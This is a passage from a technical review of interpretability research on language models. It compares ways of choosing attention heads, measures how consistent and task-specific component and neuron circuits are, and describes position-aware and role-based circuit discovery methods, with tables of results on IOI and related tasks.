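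They combined the retrieval scores with similar scores for general ability and kept ordinary attention in a quarter of the heads. The table compares ways of choosing that quarter. It shows average accuracy on texts of 64,000 to 256,000 tokens, beyond the original model's limit of 32,000.

| How the heads with ordinary attention were chosen | Simple retrieval | Harder retrieval |
|---|---|---|
| same fixed heads in every layer | 62.6 | 13.7 |
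| at random within each layer | 65.3 | 17.4 |
| at random across the model | 33.0 | 5.3 |
| most important within each layer | 65.2 | 16.0 |
| most important across the model | 81.7 | 25.9 |

Choosing the most important heads across the whole model clearly worked best. Choosing them within each layer did no better than chance at these lengths, but it helped on shorter texts (91.1 against 87.1 on simple retrieval). Much of the long-text gain must therefore come from letting some layers keep more ordinary heads than others. The prompts used to measure importance came from the same benchmark as the test but were much shorter, at about 4,000 tokens.

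This is a good case for components as units of intervention. The researchers measured how much each head matters for retrieval and, in part, which other heads it feeds, without needing to find out whether it was a detector, an inhibitor or a mover. But the resulting list of heads applies to one trained model, so building the same design from another model requires repeating the measurements.

Editing provides weaker support for explanations based on components. Several methods change a stored fact by altering particular weight matrices. Li and Subramani warn that such a change can affect other behaviours that use the same matrices, and point to earlier studies in which edits had unintended effects. They also cite a 2023 study by Hase and colleagues, which found that researchers cannot straightforwardly infer where to edit a fact from knowing which components matter for it.

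### Stable components and specific neurons

How far an edit's effects spread depends on whether the parts used for one task are also used for others. Li and Subramani's comparison, discussed earlier for whole components, also covers single neurons in the MLP blocks. It uses five models, which are the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, and Qwen3 4B. Each model has 234 to 1,188 components and about 229,000 to 350,000 neurons. The six tasks were addition, Boolean logic, IOI, a multiple-choice question about colours, and an easy and a hard set of science questions.

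For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they estimated how much every unit mattered and kept the top 10 per cent. A task's circuit consists of the units that made the cut on at least half of its prompts. Two measurements follow from this:

- *consistency* is the share of a single prompt's circuit that belongs to the task's circuit;
- the *specificity gap* is the accuracy a task loses when its own circuit is set to zero, minus the average loss from zeroing the circuits of the other five tasks.

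If zeroing the addition circuit lowered the addition score by 60 points, and zeroing the circuits for unrelated tasks lowered it by 59 on average, the gap would be 1 point. The addition circuit would matter for addition, but hardly more than the others. EAP-IG and RelP, in the table below, estimate a unit's importance without patching each unit separately.

| Units | Method | Median consistency | Specificity gap |
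|---|---|---|---|
| heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

The model uses nearly the same components on every prompt of a task, but it also uses many of them on other tasks. Only a small fraction of the neurons that matter on one prompt also matter on half of the task's other prompts, but zeroing those neurons harms the task much more than zeroing another task's neurons does. In Gemma 2 2B, features from sparse autoencoders were about as specific to a task as neurons and only slightly more consistent across its prompts.

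Indirect object identification (IOI) is an exception, because zeroing its neuron circuit left accuracy on the task unchanged. One possible reason is that attention heads, which a neuron circuit doesn't include, perform most of the computation specific to IOI. The MLP blocks still matter in some way, at least in GPT-2 small.

Most of the components that tasks share are MLP blocks, which make up 93.5 and 98.5 per cent of the circuits that EAP-IG found in the two Gemma models. Each block contains thousands of neurons, so it is not surprising that many tasks need the same one. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six tasks shared 14 MLP blocks and three attention heads. One head mostly attends to the start of the text. The other two attend to whichever tokens are relevant to the task, so they may play the same general role in every task.

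A few components were specific to one task. Li and Subramani compared tasks in pairs and zeroed only the components that belonged to one of the two circuits, counting just those that appeared on every prompt. Zeroing the components exclusive to addition removed 95 per cent of the accuracy on addition and 25 per cent on the other tasks. For the other five tasks, zeroing the supposedly exclusive components harmed other tasks about as much as their own, or more.

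A list of components therefore helps one predict fairly well which components the model will use on a new prompt of the same task, but it is a poor guide to which tasks the model will do worse on if they are removed. A description in terms of roles might help with both predictions, if different neurons perform the same operation on different prompts. Li and Subramani did not assign roles to the neurons, so their results don't show whether this happens. One could test it by grouping the neurons by what they respond to and what they write, then checking whether the groups recur where the individual neurons don't.

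### Searches guided by function

Researchers have also used functions to find circuits. Most automatic searches give each edge a single score for the whole prompt by adding up its effects at every token. Haklay, Orgad and colleagues (2025) show in *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* that these effects can cancel out. An edge that scores 100 at one token and −100 at another gets a total of zero, so the search discards it. On IOI in GPT-2 small, adding up scores this way replaced 17.1 per cent of the top 1 per cent of edges, compared with 3.9 per cent for ordinary variation between samples of prompts.

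Haklay and colleagues score each edge separately at each token. This works only if corresponding tokens are at the same position in every prompt, which is rarely true of ordinary text, so they divide prompts into spans that have the same function across prompts. In sentences about how long something lasted, "war" and "Black Plague" both belong to the span "Subject", even though "Black Plague" is longer. They add up the scores within each span, build a circuit over spans, and convert it back into edges between tokens for each prompt.

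On the task of completing a range of years in GPT-2 small, scoring edges by position gave circuits about as faithful as those that ignore position, with orders of magnitude fewer edges. Circuits built over spans of tokens also reached high faithfulness at much smaller sizes on IOI in GPT-2 small and Llama-3-8B, and on a gender bias test in Llama-3-8B. Part of the saving comes from how edges are counted, because a circuit that ignores position must include an edge at every token or at none.

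The choice of spans also affects how faithful a circuit is. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet divided the prompts about years without information about GPT-2, it treated the four digits of the starting year as one span, and small circuits were less faithful. When it also received a record of which tokens most influenced GPT-2's output, it separated the first two digits from the last two, as the researchers had done, and the circuits were about as faithful as theirs. A division that makes sense to a reader may therefore differ from the one the model uses.

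These functions belong to parts of the prompt, not parts of the network, and the nodes and edges in the circuits are still ordinary components and connections. The study supports one element of a role-based description, stating a condition by function. An inhibitor attends to the second "John" wherever it appears, whereas a circuit tied to the tenth token would not work on a longer sentence. The method still requires the spans to come in the same order in every prompt.

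Zheng, He and colleagues (2026), in *S³martCirc*, assign functions to the components themselves. Their search uses the two broad roles described earlier, passing information on and transforming it. Each head or neuron gets three weights that should add up to one: c_u for being unimportant, c_p for passing information on and c_f for transforming it. After a warm-up, training alternates between two steps. The first looks for a circuit that matches the full model's predictions and gives the right answer. The second assigns roles to the important components by minimising

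−c_f × FI − c_p / FI

where FI is the relative change in the similarities between tokens from the component's input to its output. If FI is 2, a full weight on transforming contributes −2 and a full weight on passing on contributes −0.5, so the component counts as transforming. The dividing line is at FI = 1. For single neurons this measure is very crude. A neuron outputs one number per token, and the normalisation in the formula reduces that number to its sign.

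The main test measures how much the model depends on the circuit by removing it and recording the loss in accuracy. It does not show whether the circuit works on its own. In each case below, the strongest competing method was activation patching.

| Model and task | Search with roles | Activation patching |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, IOI | 96% lost, 76 nodes | 71% lost, 39 nodes |
| GPT-2, acronyms | 98% lost, 60 nodes | 55% lost, 35 nodes |
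| Llama 3.2 1B, IOI | 69% lost, 35 nodes | 59% lost, 13 nodes |
| Qwen 3 1.7B, IOI | 100% lost, 16 nodes | 33% lost, 12 nodes |

Removing the circuits found with roles does more damage, but those circuits are also larger, about twice the size or more in GPT-2 and Llama. Removing about 77 random nodes from GPT-2 had no effect on IOI, so size alone does not explain the damage. The results for Llama varied so much between runs (a standard deviation of about 42 points for both methods) that the difference between the methods means little. The circuits are closest in size in Qwen, but the activation patching figure for that model comes from a single run.

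It is also uncertain whether the roles produced the gain. When Zheng and colleagues finished the search before assigning any roles, the loss on acronyms fell from 98 to 4 per cent, which suggests that alternating between the steps helps a great deal. But the expression above gets smaller whenever an important component receives more weight in either role, so the second step also encourages the search to keep the components it has already chosen. Assigning the two roles at random would separate this effect from that of the roles, but Zheng and colleagues only changed the order of the steps or left out the warm-up in their comparisons.

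The search recovered four of the eight heads in an earlier account of the acronym circuit. As expected, it classed a previous token head as passing information on and a letter mover as transforming it. Two other heads, 8.11 and 10.10, had each shown two functions in the earlier work, depending on the intervention. The search put them in different classes, which Zheng and colleagues attribute to their method recording only what a head mostly does across many samples.

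### Four predictions

The table compares what someone could predict about IOI and related tasks from either a list of heads with their measured effects or a chain of roles with no heads named. The last row covers editing the model, which requires different information from each description.

| Change | Prediction from the list of heads | Prediction from the chain of roles | What researchers found |
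|---|---|---|---|
| A new prompt in which both names occur twice | the same heads matter, with no prediction about the answer | the detectors mark both names, so the preference for "Mary" shrinks | in GPT-2 small, the same heads mattered most and the logit difference fell from 3.48 to 2.12 |
| An ablation of the three movers | a large loss, because these heads have the largest direct effects | a large loss unless other heads can fill the role, with no indication of which ones | the logit difference fell by 5 per cent, and backups did part of the work |
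| A retrained model | none, because head numbers are arbitrary | if the model has learned the chain, some heads detect, some inhibit and some move, in that order | Pythia models have a similar chain in other heads, but tiny models trained only on IOI do not need it |
| An edit | which weights to change, but not what else depends on them | which signal to change and how the movers will respond, but not where the weights are | redirecting idle inhibitors in GPT-2 Medium improved its answers about colours, while zeroing one task's components usually harmed other tasks about as much |
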